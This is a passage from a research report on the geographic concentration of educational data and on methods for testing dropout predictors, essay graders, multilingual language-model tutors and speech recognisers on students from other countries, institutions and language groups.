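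Staffing may also matter. Releasing student data takes a lawyer, an ethics committee, someone to clean the files and someone to answer questions for years afterwards. A large research university employs these people, but a small teaching college usually doesn't. This is a plausible partial explanation for why the data within a country come from few institutions, but there is no count to support it.

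### Convenience

Researchers who can't get other people's records can still study students at their own university, and this is common in psychology. Arnett found that in 2007, psychology undergraduates made up 67% of the American samples in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and 80% of the samples in the journal's studies from other countries. Adding countries to a dataset will not make its institutions much more varied if each new team also recruits its own students.

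The other convenient choice is a dataset that many researchers already use. A new method for predicting students' answers is easier to publish if the author can compare it with earlier methods on the same data. This is sensible for each researcher, but it keeps the field's research concentrated on a few platforms, such as the American ASSISTments system.

New projects can also rely on existing data. DrivenData, an American company that runs data-science competitions, built a platform for open educational data. *Launching the K-12 AI Infrastructure Platform* (Bull) lists the platform's first nine datasets, all of which already existed. They include GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that AI developers have used for years, and a set of graded science answers that researchers were already working on in 2013. GSM8k and SciQ, a set of science questions, contain no answers from students,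 so how representative they are depends on whose curriculum and whose English they contain. The platform also launched a competition with $50,000 in prizes to predict students' answers from tutoring transcripts. Prizes like this draw researchers to whatever data the organisers already have.

### Money for new data

The platform is part of the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program, the largest funding scheme described here. Digital Promise (2025) launched the program with $26 million over four years to pay for datasets, models and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that anyone can use for free. Six American philanthropies support it, including the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. Its director, Jeremy Roschelle, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that education has no established way of collecting datasets for AI (*Penn GSE to support $26 million program, develop educational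 artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The opening round concentrated on formative assessment, which is how teachers find out what pupils understand while they are still learning. Digital Promise's *Apply Now for the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program's First Grant Cycle* (2026) offered between $50,000 and $250,000 for projects of six to twelve months. Digital Promise (2026) then named four recipients out of about 30 that it expects to fund in all:

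- Learning Equality, for a benchmark on spotting misconceptions in pupils' science answers
- Princeton University, for simulated students that need less human data
- Cornell University's National Tutoring Observatory, for ranking speech-recognition systems on educational recordings
- Stanford University, for a dataset to support formative assessment

Only the Stanford project lists a dataset as its product, and three of the four grants went to some of the richest universities in the world. The programme does aim for better representation within the United States. It favours pupils whom schools have served badly, and its respondents asked for data on multilingual pupils and on children with different dialects and accents. But respondents also wanted models that match US state curriculum standards. If the programme succeeds, American data will become better and more varied, and the gap between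 the United States and other countries may well widen.

Other places also receive funding, mostly in smaller amounts and for other purposes. Three of the Gates Foundation's published grant records concern poorer countries: *Fab Inc. Limited* (2024), *Fab AI Foundation* (2025) and *Fab AI Foundation* (2026). Another, *Digital Promise Global* (2025), concerns the United States. The UK government's *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity* describes a public store of teaching material for AI companies.

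| Where | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| United States, the K-12 programme | $26 million | Open datasets, models and benchmarks |
| United States, Gates to Digital Promise | $9.5 million | AI models for schools and maths materials |
| United Kingdom, content store | £3 million | Pooled curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work |
| Low- and middle-income countries, Gates to Fab Inc. | $4.2 million | AI tools, shared knowledge and local partnerships |
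| Africa and worldwide, Gates to Fab AI | $3.9 million | Benchmarks and standards of evidence |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, Gates to Fab AI | $4.0 million | Adapting small open models for classrooms |

The $9.5 million may be part of the $26 million, but this is unclear from the record. The three grants for poorer countries total $12.1 million. Even if all of it went to sub-Saharan Africa, it would come to about 4 cents for each of the region's 300 million or more school-age children, compared with nearly 50 cents per pupil for the American programme. The purposes also differ, as there is no mention in the three records of collecting new data from learners, although adapting a model for African classrooms will probably require some. The British store is closer in purpose to the American programme, and it is an example of another way to fund data, in which a government spends a few million pounds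 to pool pupils' work it already holds.

ADQ, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, and the Gates Foundation plan a fund to expand proven educational technology across sub-Saharan Africa. If more children used these products, companies would collect more records, but researchers elsewhere would benefit only if the fund's contracts required companies to share them.

### How the causes combine

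None of these causes looks strong enough by itself to explain a 47-fold gap. They could still produce one together, because a record has to get past all of them. Here is an invented country compared with the United States, with the same number of learners:

| Step | Chance relative to an American learner |
|---|---|
| The learner uses a platform that keeps records | 1/3 |
| A researcher studies that platform | 1/4 |
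| The holder releases the data | 1/2 |
| The paper appears where the field looks | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/48 |

None of these disadvantages is extreme on its own. But even if everyone in the country were online, eliminating the first disadvantage, its learners would still be only a sixteenth as likely as Americans to appear in an open dataset. This may be why decades of growth in internet access have done so little to diversify the data.

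The handicaps also reinforce one another. At LAK, countries whose researchers write about similar topics collaborate more. Pairs of countries that had co-authored papers scored 0.84 on average for topic similarity (1 means identical), while pairs that had not scored 0.65. Researchers may seek out people who share their interests, or may come to share interests by working together. Either way, a researcher whose local problems are unusual has fewer potential partners. A Taiwanese paper on indexing the content of paper-based exams scored only 0.53 for similarity to the mainstream work on automated feedback, though many of the world's pupils still sit their exams on paper. Researchers with fewer partners publish fewer papers, which leads to fewer citations and a weaker case for the next grant.

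The same process can help a country once it has some presence in the field, and Brazil may be an example. It hosted one of the main conferences in 2004, it has a public funder that is among the main supporters of LAK papers, and it publishes records from a national exam. It now ranks third in the count of open datasets, behind the United States and China. A single case can't show which of these advantages mattered most. But 17 of Brazil's 23 LAK papers have an Australian co-author, so most of its work at the conference came through partnership with a country that was already well established there.

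## How to test a model in a country or institution it was not trained on

Because the data come from so few places, many school systems have to choose between an imported model and none at all. They can find out whether the imported one works for their own students with a modest amount of local data, as long as the data include outcomes. Suppose a company offers Peru's education ministry a dropout model that it trained on American pupils. The ministry could test the model in five steps:

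1. Take a past cohort of Peruvian pupils whose outcomes it knows, and set some of them aside as a test group.
2. Run the American model on the test group exactly as the company would install it.
3. Train a local model on the remaining pupils, using the same variables, and run it on the same test group.
4. Compare the two models overall and for each group of pupils that matters.
5. Check whether the predicted risks match what happened, and count the pupils who dropped out without a warning.

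The local model is useful for comparison even if the ministry never plans to use it. If the American model scores badly, it may suit only Americans, or dropout in Peru may be hard to predict from these variables at all. Baker, Corbett and Gowda (2013), in *Generalizing Automated Detection of the Robustness of Student Learning*, met this problem when they tried detectors from a genetics tutor on a new population of high-school students. The detector of whether students could apply their knowledge to new problems lost little accuracy. The detector of how well prepared they were for future learning lost more, partly because this was harder to infer in the new population in any case. The comparison has four possible results:

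| Imported model | Local model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | About as good | The imported model carries over |
| Poor | Good | The variables are informative, but the imported model uses them wrongly |
| Poor | Poor | The variables contain little information about the outcome there |
| Good | Poor | There are too few local pupils to train on |

The test group should resemble the pupils on whom the ministry will use the model, usually next year's pupils. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained its models on students who entered university before autumn 2019 and tested them on the autumn 2019 entrants. Putting whole schools in the test group is also safer. If pupils from one school are in both the training and test groups, the local model can learn patterns specific to that school and score higher than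 it would in a new one.

### Choosing a score

Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor score when the outcome is rare. Here are two models for an invented group of 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom have the outcome ("positives"):

| | Positives it gets right | Negatives it gets right | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful model | 72 of 100 | 640 of 900 | 71.2% | 71.6% |
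| A model that always answers "no" | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right. For the useful model, it is the average of 72% and 71.1%, or about 72%. The model that always answers "no" has higher plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing.

Balanced accuracy does not show how many of the model's flags are wrong. The useful model flags 332 pupils, and only 72 of those flags (22%) are correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, but not if it loses a pupil their place on a course.

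The score also has a margin of error, which depends mostly on the number of positives. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 76%, and it is wider if the pupils come from only a few schools. If 5% of pupils drop out, the ministry needs a test group of 2,000 pupils to include 100 dropouts.

Another common score is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative. As with balanced accuracy, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the cut-off above which the model flags a pupil. It helps to report both, because a high AUC with a low balanced accuracy can mean that the model ranks pupils well but has the wrong cut-off, which is easy to fix.

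A model is well calibrated if, among the pupils it gives a 30% risk of dropping out, about 30% do drop out.

A test should report separately the share of at-risk students the model misses, because those students get no help. Marist College's early-warning model missed 15% of at-risk students at Marist. At four partner institutions, according to Gardner and colleagues, it missed between 16% and 39%, with an average of 25%.

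### An American model in 65 countries

Li, Song and colleagues (2021) carried out this kind of test in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, using data on 459,842 students in 65 countries. The data came from the 2015 round of PISA, the OECD's survey of fifteen-year-olds, which gives a science test and a long questionnaire to a nationally representative sample in each country.

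A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on 4,572 American students to identify those in the top 10% of their own country in science, based on their answers about home, school and attitudes. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71.6% on about 1,140 other American students.

The model's average score abroad was 60.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept slightly less than half of the advantage over guessing that it had in the United States. It did best in Sweden, at 74%, and worst in Indonesia, at 50%. Sweden's lead over the United States may be luck, because only about 114 of the American test students were in the top 10%, so the US score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

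The American model was less accurate in countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income. The correlation was 0.86, so the index accounts for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy between countries. In Indonesia, Vietnam and Moldova, the least developed countries in the data, the model was no better than chance.

Li and colleagues also trained a local model for each country. The local models did significantly better than the American one, and their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the index (−0.01). Models trained on local data therefore predicted students in poorer countries as well as students in rich ones.

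To see which predictors change, Li and colleagues fitted a separate regression in each of 53 countries with about 200 shared variables, and compared the weights:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong sign of high achievement in the United States, weaker in less developed countries | Personal ambition, enjoyment of science |
| Sign of low achievement in the United States, negligible in less developed countries | Fear of tests |
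| More important in less developed countries | Eating dinner, access to computers for scientific simulations |
| No consistent change | Watching television after school, beliefs about how science works |

Books at home also mattered less in less developed countries. The weights of students' attitudes varied more with development than those of school, family and factual student variables such as grade and gender. Li and colleagues suggest that schools in rich countries reward self-directed ambition, while students elsewhere work more from duty or to please their families, motives that PISA barely measures. This is plausible, but the regressions can't confirm it. Students in different countries may also understand the same attitude question differently.

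### How far to trust the result

Li and colleagues tested the American model as a careless buyer might install it. They filled foreign students' blank answers with the American median, so an Indonesian who skipped the question about books at home was given a typical American number. They argue that this is realistic because a buyer may not know the local figures. But a ministry that runs the test has local data and could use local medians instead. American medians are least accurate for the students who differ most from Americans, so this choice probably created part of the link with development, though the paper doesn't report how much.

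The cut-off may matter more. Li and colleagues defined the top 10% within each country, so a tenth of Indonesian students are in it, however few books they own. A model trained on American students might give nearly all Indonesian students low scores because they have few computers and books at home. It would then predict that almost none of them are in the top 10%, and its balanced accuracy would be about 50% even if it ranked them fairly well.

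The results for other tasks fit this explanation. When the model was used to identify the top half of students, it missed more of them in less developed countries but wrongly selected fewer of the others. When it was used to identify the bottom 10%, it caught more of them in those countries but also wrongly flagged more of the others. In both cases, it underrated students in less developed countries.

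A better cut-off would not fix the whole problem. The AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, also tended to be lower in less developed countries, with a correlation of 0.67 between AUC and development for both of these tasks. The American model therefore ranked students less well in those countries, although the 50% in Indonesia probably exaggerates how badly it ranked them there.

The correlation between balanced accuracy and development was only 0.28 for the bottom 10%, the result most relevant to early-warning systems. Li and colleagues overstate their finding when they describe the pattern as the same for all three tasks.

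The comparison with local models also has a weakness. Li and colleagues let each local forest use all the variables its country had collected, so some local models may have had information that the American model lacked. The paper is a preprint, and it gives the number of American variables as 165 in one place and 283 in another. It also includes no low-income country, so the trend from Sweden to Indonesia may not extend to the poorest countries.

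Despite these problems, an American model probably does lose accuracy in less developed countries, and local data can probably restore it. The size of the loss is much less certain.

### Universities that could share a model

Gardner and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they predicted whether first-year students at four public universities in the United States would return the following autumn. Privacy rules made it hard to pool student records, so each university trained its own model and shared only the model's weights.

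A university could then borrow one other university's model, or average the predictions of the other three. Of the 12 possible single loans, 3 were significantly worse than the borrower's own model. The largest loss was 0.094 of AUC. Averaging worked better:

| University | First-year students who return | Change in AUC from using the other three's average instead of a local model | Approximate 95% interval |
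|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.022 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| B | 57% | +0.025 | −0.10 to +0.15 |
| C | 94% | −0.050 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| D | 98% | +0.003 | −0.13 to +0.13 |

None of the four changes is statistically significant, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that the average performs as well as a local model. But the evidence for B and D is weak, because B is small and hardly anyone leaves D. The data would also fit a loss of about 0.1 at either. At C, the average was probably somewhat worse. A university with no data of its own would still do well to average the borrowed models, because it couldn't tell in advance which one would perform badly. Combining the borrowed models with local data did not improve performance further.

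White students made up 13% of the training data at one university and 73% at another, and the training sets ranged from about 1,000 to 30,000 students. But all the universities were public and American, and all the students were new entrants to four-year degrees. The predictors were data that American registrars routinely record, such as school grades, admission-test scores and courses failed. Even so, it took a year to put the four sets of records into a common format.

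These universities had different mixes of students and very different dropout rates, but a failed course or a low test score meant much the same thing at each. Moving a model between them is an easier test than the one Li and colleagues set, and it gives little evidence of how a model trained in Arizona would perform in Indonesia.

In the study, the weights of the four local models scored between 0.17 and 0.46 for similarity to one another, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Yet the models often predicted about equally well, probably because related variables can stand in for each other. Different weights in different countries are therefore a hint that a model will fail abroad, but only a test on local outcomes can confirm it.

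### Nearby universities that could not

In *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026) found much worse transfer between two German universities in the same metropolitan region. They followed 389 students in three theoretical computer science courses, two at University A and one at University B, that all used the same practice software. The models used students' activity to predict who would fail or nearly fail the exam.

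Models trained on a course at University A performed close to random at University B. One reason is the size of the at-risk group, which was 62% and 56% in the two courses at A but 14% at B. Another is that the same behaviour had different causes. University A gave bonus points for completed exercises, while University B required a minimum number of points to sit the exam. Many students at B stopped submitting exercises once they had enough points, so a student who was inactive late in the term might not have been at risk. B also hosted its slides and forum elsewhere, so the researchers had no record of clicks on them.

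Random forests, the most flexible models, reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on the course they were trained on, which suggests that they had largely memorised its 104 students. They did not keep this advantage on the other courses. A simpler regression scored 0.73 to 0.81 on its training course but was the most stable on the others. A supplier's score on its own data can therefore be a poor guide to which model will perform best elsewhere.

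Schwerter and colleagues also reset the cut-off so that the model flagged the right share of students in the new course. This improved its decisions a good deal but left the AUC unchanged. The result is a best case, because resetting the cut-off this way assumes that the university knows the share in advance.

The predicted risks at B remained too high even after a standard statistical correction. Simple arithmetic shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a model from a course where 56% are at risk gives a student a 60% risk:

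- The student's odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the odds for the whole course are 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27, so the student's record multiplies the odds by 1.18.
- In a course where 14% are at risk, the starting odds are 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163.
- The same record then gives odds of 1.18 × 0.163 = 0.19, which is a risk of 16%.

A tutor who believed the 60% would spend time on a student who will very probably pass. The correction works only if the record is equally informative in both courses, which it probably wasn't at these two universities.

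### Testing group by group

A model can also fail for some students within the country where it was built. *Population validity for educational data mining models* (Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues, 2014), the study of urban, suburban and rural pupils described in the first section, found that emotion detectors for the ASSISTments system transferred better between urban and suburban pupils than to rural ones. A detector trained on all three groups performed worse within each group than that group's own detector, but it worked more widely than any of those did.

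Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found less of a problem. They used a year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform, grouped the students by demographics and how they typically used the platform, and trained an emotion detector on each group. Each group's own detector worked only slightly better for that group than detectors trained on other groups. The two studies used different software and formed their groups differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The larger number of students may have helped, because a detector trained on many ways of working depends less on the habits of one classroom.

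The choice of groups affects what a test can find. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, asked American middle-school pupils to complete the sentence "I am" in their own words, up to twenty times, and grouped them by their answers. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, for pupils who named a particular West African nationality, and 0.66 for pupils who named other origins. Under the usual American categories, most of these pupils would simply be classed as Black. The analysis covered only 95 pupils, and Nasiar and colleagues treat such gaps as reasons to investigate further, not as proof of bias. They also cite a 2024 study that compared regional groups within the Philippines. Few studies have used such groups, although region may be a better guide than race in a country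 with many languages.

Accuracy can differ between groups even when the training data represent the whole country. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of models that predict success at college, used nationally representative data and still reports more errors for Black and Hispanic students. *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) compares university students by nationality, gender, admission grade, and the type and location of their school. Among students who stayed, those with low admission grades had received higher predicted risks than those with high grades. Some of this difference is unavoidable if low grades do go with dropout, because a well-calibrated model then has to give students with low grades higher risks, including the ones who stay.

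A model's accuracy also needs checking for combinations of characteristics, such as sex and minority status. Gardner and colleagues found larger accuracy gaps when they grouped students by both than by either alone. The AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.12 to 0.32 for local models, and generally no larger for borrowed ones. Part of these gaps must be noise, because the largest difference among several small groups is almost always above zero, even when the model serves them equally well.

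### Missing behaviour

The obvious remedy for a group that a model serves badly is to add more of its members to the data. Cock, Saltini and colleagues, in *Investigation of behavioral Differences*, a 2024 study, give a reason to doubt that this is always enough. They trained models to predict from students' clicks who needed help, using two datasets that each contained a larger and a smaller group:

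| | Beer's Law, a science simulation | TugLet, a tug-of-war game |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 254, in one European country | 1,746, in two countries |
| Smaller group | 30%, from one language area | 27%, from one country |
| Difference in accuracy between groups | None that was significant | Large |

In both datasets the groups behaved differently, even among students who understood the material equally well. The smaller group was about as small in each, but only the TugLet model treated the groups unequally. It did better for the smaller group by F1 score, which accounts for both missed students and false alarms. Cock and colleagues found that the network's inner layers separated the two countries more clearly than they separated students who understood from students who didn't. The smaller group had distinctive habits, and the model seems to have relied on them.

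Cock and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from which behaviours the data contained, and less from the number of students in each group, so counting students would not have revealed the cause. They suggest balancing the data by type of behaviour, though they did not test this. They accept that two small datasets can't establish a general rule.

The TugLet results also show why missed students need a separate count. The model had almost the same AUC in both countries and a better F1 score for the smaller one, but it missed a larger share of the smaller country's struggling students and gave more false alarms in the larger country. If the goal is to find children who need help, the model arguably served the smaller country worse.

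### When a model is likely to carry over

A ministry might hope to skip the test if its students resemble those a model was trained on. *The alignment between contextual and model generalization* (Ren and Chan, 2024) studied how well that works, using PISA 2015 data on 48,903 poorer students in 30 countries. Ren and Chan sorted the countries into groups and measured how closely each country's students resembled those in the rest of its group on 28 variables. For each country, they then trained models on the rest of its group and used them to predict the country's science scores.

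Within groups of countries based on region or national income, closer resemblance went with slightly smaller errors, with average correlations between −0.16 and −0.26. When software grouped the countries by their statistical profiles, the correlation was +0.24, so closer resemblance went with larger errors. Resemblance is a weak guide to how well a model will transfer because it captures differences in the mix of students but can miss differences in how their characteristics relate to outcomes.

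Ren and Chan also found some of the smallest errors among the countries with the lowest incomes. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding, but Ren and Chan trained their models on data from countries with similar incomes, not from the United States. They also measured errors in raw test points, and these errors tend to be smaller where scores vary less.

Models have transferred best when their variables keep the same meaning in the new setting. Grades, credits and failed courses kept theirs across four American universities, and *Non-overlapping leave future out validation (nolfo)* (Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models that predict graduation carried over between school districts. Clicks are riskier because a teacher's rules can change what they indicate, and attitudes are riskier because their link with achievement varies with national development.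 A model that uses clicks or attitudes may need new local data even when the two countries seem similar.

Training on data from several places also helps. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes experiments on predicting success in large online courses. A model trained on many courses, using information about each course as well as students' behaviour, did 11.45% better on average than models transferred from a single course. This fits the result for averaged models at the American universities, but courses or universities from one country may still share that country's peculiarities.

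A ministry with no records of past outcomes can still test an imported model by letting it make predictions for a year, hiding them from teachers, and comparing them with what happens. If teachers could see the predictions, a teacher who acted on a warning may keep the pupil in school, and the correct warning would then look like a false alarm.

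## How to test a language model across languages and school systems

The dropout models in the previous section learned from tables of student records, and a ministry can at least ask whose records they were. Many newer automated tutors and essay graders run on a general-purpose language model, which is harder to check. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then pays people to rate its answers and trains it further on those ratings. Buyers rely on benchmarks to decide whether it is good enough. A few countries and languages can dominate the text, the ratings or the benchmarks. A school can't inspect the text or find out who the raters were, so it has to judge the model by its answers.

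The imbalance in training text is roughly known because much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In March 2025, the archive was 42.8% English, 0.20% Hindi and 0.02% Telugu. English has more than 100 times as much text per speaker as Telugu, which has 96 million speakers.

Benchmarks can be just as local. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) presents two tests of what a model knows about teaching and recommends them for choosing models for lesson planners and assessment tools. Both tests are built from the Chilean education ministry's exams for teachers. Such exams are a good source of questions, but a high score shows agreement with Chile's idea of good teaching, which a ministry in Kenya or Japan may not share.

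### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, tested six language models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. They chose four tasks that a teacher might hand over:

- **Spotting misconceptions.** The model sees a maths question and a pupil's wrong answer, and picks the misconception behind it from four options.
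- **Choosing feedback.** The model picks, again from four options, the comment that fits the pupil's wrong answer.
- **Tutoring.** The model talks to a weaker model that plays the pupil, and tries to lead it to the right answer without giving the answer away.
- **Grading translations.** The model marks a translation and a copy with one word swapped for a random one, and has to give the copy a lower mark.

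Each result rests on 1,000 examples, or 200 for tutoring. Here are the scores for GPT-4o, the best of the six, on the first three tasks, next to the average for all six models:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Misconceptions (GPT-4o) | Feedback (GPT-4o) | Tutoring (GPT-4o) | Average of all models on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 97.6% | 53.4% | 94.7% | 70.9% |
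| Farsi | 0.74% | 94.8% | 50.2% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Arabic | 0.68% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| Ukrainian | 0.62% | 95.7% | 50.3% | 91.2% | 67.8% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 94.5% | 48.7% | 90.5% | 63.1% |
| Czech | 0.10% | 96.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 55.3% |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 95.2% | 45.2% | 50.1% | 49.7% |

How much performance drops depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o could spot a misconception almost as well in Telugu as in English, but its tutoring score fell by nearly half. In Czech it gave the answer away in 32.5% of conversations, compared with 2.5% in English. A school that had tested it only on multiple-choice questions would have missed these problems. Translation grading has no English baseline, but GPT-4o scored 77% in Telugu and between 91% and 99% in the other languages.

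Models tend to score higher in languages with more training text, but the gain is far from proportional. English has 58 times as much text as Farsi, yet the models scored less than 5 points higher in English on average. The large losses are in languages with very little text. Six languages are too few to show the shape of the relationship, and the Czech figure is doubtful. The same table in the paper lists 566 million articles for the Czech Wikipedia, an obvious misprint, and a 0.10% share of the text looks low for a country with a busy web. If the true share is nearer 1%, Czech had the most text of the six and still ranked second from bottom.

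Gupta and colleagues give a different reason for the Czech result. The tutor kept switching between formal and informal Czech, which was distracting, and the Czech that teachers use in class is probably rare on the web. So the kind of training text may matter as well as the amount. The model playing the pupil may also have had poor Czech, in which case the tutor only partly explains the result.

Simply writing the instructions in English helped. The models averaged 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with instructions in the language of the task. These averages exclude the tutoring task, which was tested only with English instructions. When the instructions were in Telugu instead of English, the French model Mistral Large fell from 89.7% to 35.5% at spotting misconceptions.

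### Why a translated test can mislead

Gupta and colleagues machine-translated their material and found the sample they read harder to follow than the English. A lower score in Hindi may therefore come from the model, the translation or both. They argue that if at least one model does well in a language, the translation must have been good enough. This is convincing for misconceptions, where GPT-4o scored about 95% in every language, but it doesn't help with feedback, where no model did well even in English.

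Even a perfect translation would keep the original's content. One question is about the price of three pencils if six cost £1.50, and the list of misconceptions came from a dataset of questions written in English. A Telugu version tests whether a model can recognise those mistakes in Telugu, but pupils in Andhra Pradesh may make different ones.

Some questions can't be translated. Kiswahili often marks the plural at the start of a noun, while English usually marks it at the end, so a question about English plurals has no Kiswahili equivalent. A translated test can also overstate a model's ability, because the test's topics and phrasing stay close to the English text the model learned from.

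*Beyond translation*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes INCLUDE, a benchmark designed to avoid this. Its next version is meant to cover about 100 languages and to treat Belgian, Canadian and Swiss French separately.

A ministry can reduce the problem by reversing the direction. Local teachers write the questions in their own language, and a bilingual teacher then translates them into English for comparison. Any clumsiness now lowers the English score, so if the model still does worse in the local language, nobody can blame the translation. (Tests for students raise further difficulties, since a translated question also has to measure the same skill.)

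### What newer models have changed

Stronger models now outperform all six that Gupta and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have repeated the four tasks on them. The closest evidence comes from Fab AI, whose *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested about 120 models on what a teacher of early reading needs to know about a language. It has 135 questions on Kiswahili, written from Kenyan school materials, and 137 on English, written from British ones. One Kiswahili question asks how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in *fedha* (the answer is one).

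The leading models scored above 90% in both languages. Lelièvre and colleagues did not test any teachers, but experts they consulted thought that a trained Kiswahili teacher would score 80–90%. Smaller models did much worse in Kiswahili:

| Where the model can run | Average in English | Average in Kiswahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a data centre | 91% | 79% | 12 points |
| On a powerful desktop computer | 61% | 41% | 20 points |
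| On a phone or tablet | 47% | 24% | 23 points |

The best model small enough for a phone or tablet scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. The best of the very cheap online models scored 96.4% and 69.6%. A school without a reliable connection or much money would have to choose from these two groups, and it could learn little from an English score about how well a model handles Kiswahili. The phone figures are optimistic, because developers usually compress a model to fit it on a phone, and Lelièvre and colleagues tested nearly all of them uncompressed.

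The two tests contain different questions, so the gaps are only approximate. Lelièvre and colleagues also dropped every question that all ten models in a panel answered correctly. This removed 217 of the 377 candidate questions in English but only 85 of the 307 in Kiswahili, so the gap on an ordinary mix of questions was probably wider.

The gap in factual knowledge has therefore narrowed a lot for the best models, and much less for small ones. We don't know whether the gap in tutoring has narrowed. All the questions were in English, even those about Kiswahili, and they tested whether a model could recall facts, which is easier than holding a conversation with a seven-year-old. Fab AI is working on harder tests, in which a model must write stories using only the letter sounds that a child has already learned.

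### Grading writers with different first languages

Testing companies met this problem before language models existed. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared human raters with e-rater, a scoring program from the American testing organisation ETS, on essays from the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Average scores were almost identical for most groups. But e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher marks than people did, and it did not do so for essays from Taiwan, where people also write Chinese.

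First language can't explain that difference. A more likely cause is how people prepare for the exam, for example by memorising polished passages that a program scores highly but a human rater recognises. Bridgeman and colleagues saw the result as a reason to use e-rater only to check the human score, instead of averaging the two.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, ran the largest such test of a language model. He took Gemma 3, an open model from Google, after further training on 480 essays with human marks, and had it grade 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The essays came from speakers of 11 first languages, with 1,100 from each. Human raters had put every essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band for 78% of them. This average hides large differences:

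| Essays that the model put in the same band as the human raters | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Essays in the medium band | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Essays in the high band | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The model tended to move German speakers' essays up and Japanese speakers' essays down. On a five-point scale, writers with a European first language scored higher than East Asian writers in the same band. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band.

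A fair grader would also produce some gap, because the bands are wide. Raters put 61% of the German speakers and 17% of the Japanese speakers in the high band, so the Germans in that band were probably nearer the top of it. If scores in each region follow a bell curve, the shares in each band imply a gap of roughly 0.2 in the high band, 0.1 in the medium band and almost none in the low band. Real differences in ability could explain much of the gap in the high band and less of it in the others. Human raters' mistakes might explain some of the rest. Gayed leaves the question open, because settling it would require ETS's exact scores, which are not public, or a second set of human ratings.

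The mix of essays in the further training doesn't explain these shifts. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the 480 essays (56 and 52), yet the model lowered Korean speakers' scores and raised Spanish speakers' scores. Chinese speakers had written the most, and the model lowered their scores too. The cause may lie in the much larger body of text that Gemma learned from earlier, which outsiders can't check. Gayed also notes that a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers more than the other three groups in a 2025 study, so the pattern may not be limited to one model.

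e-rater favoured Chinese writers and Gemma marked them down, so a school can't guess the direction of an error from the last system it used. It also can't rely on the usual benchmark. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) points out that ASAP, a standard collection of 12,976 English essays, contains nothing about the writers' backgrounds, which makes it impossible to test fairness to second-language writers on it.

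### Recognising children and local accents

Reading tutors and spoken tests need software that turns speech into text. Researchers measure its accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The best systems have error rates below 5% on clean recordings.

Those recordings mostly come from working-age adults with standard accents. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems in four languages and found that good scores on clean speech did not carry over to harder conditions. Children's speech is difficult for these systems because of its higher pitch, uneven rhythm and frequent restarts. The researchers wanted recordings of children in all four languages but could include only English and Chinese, because good ones were too scarce in Japanese and Korean. They also warn against testing with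 computer-generated voices, which can make a system look far more reliable than it is.

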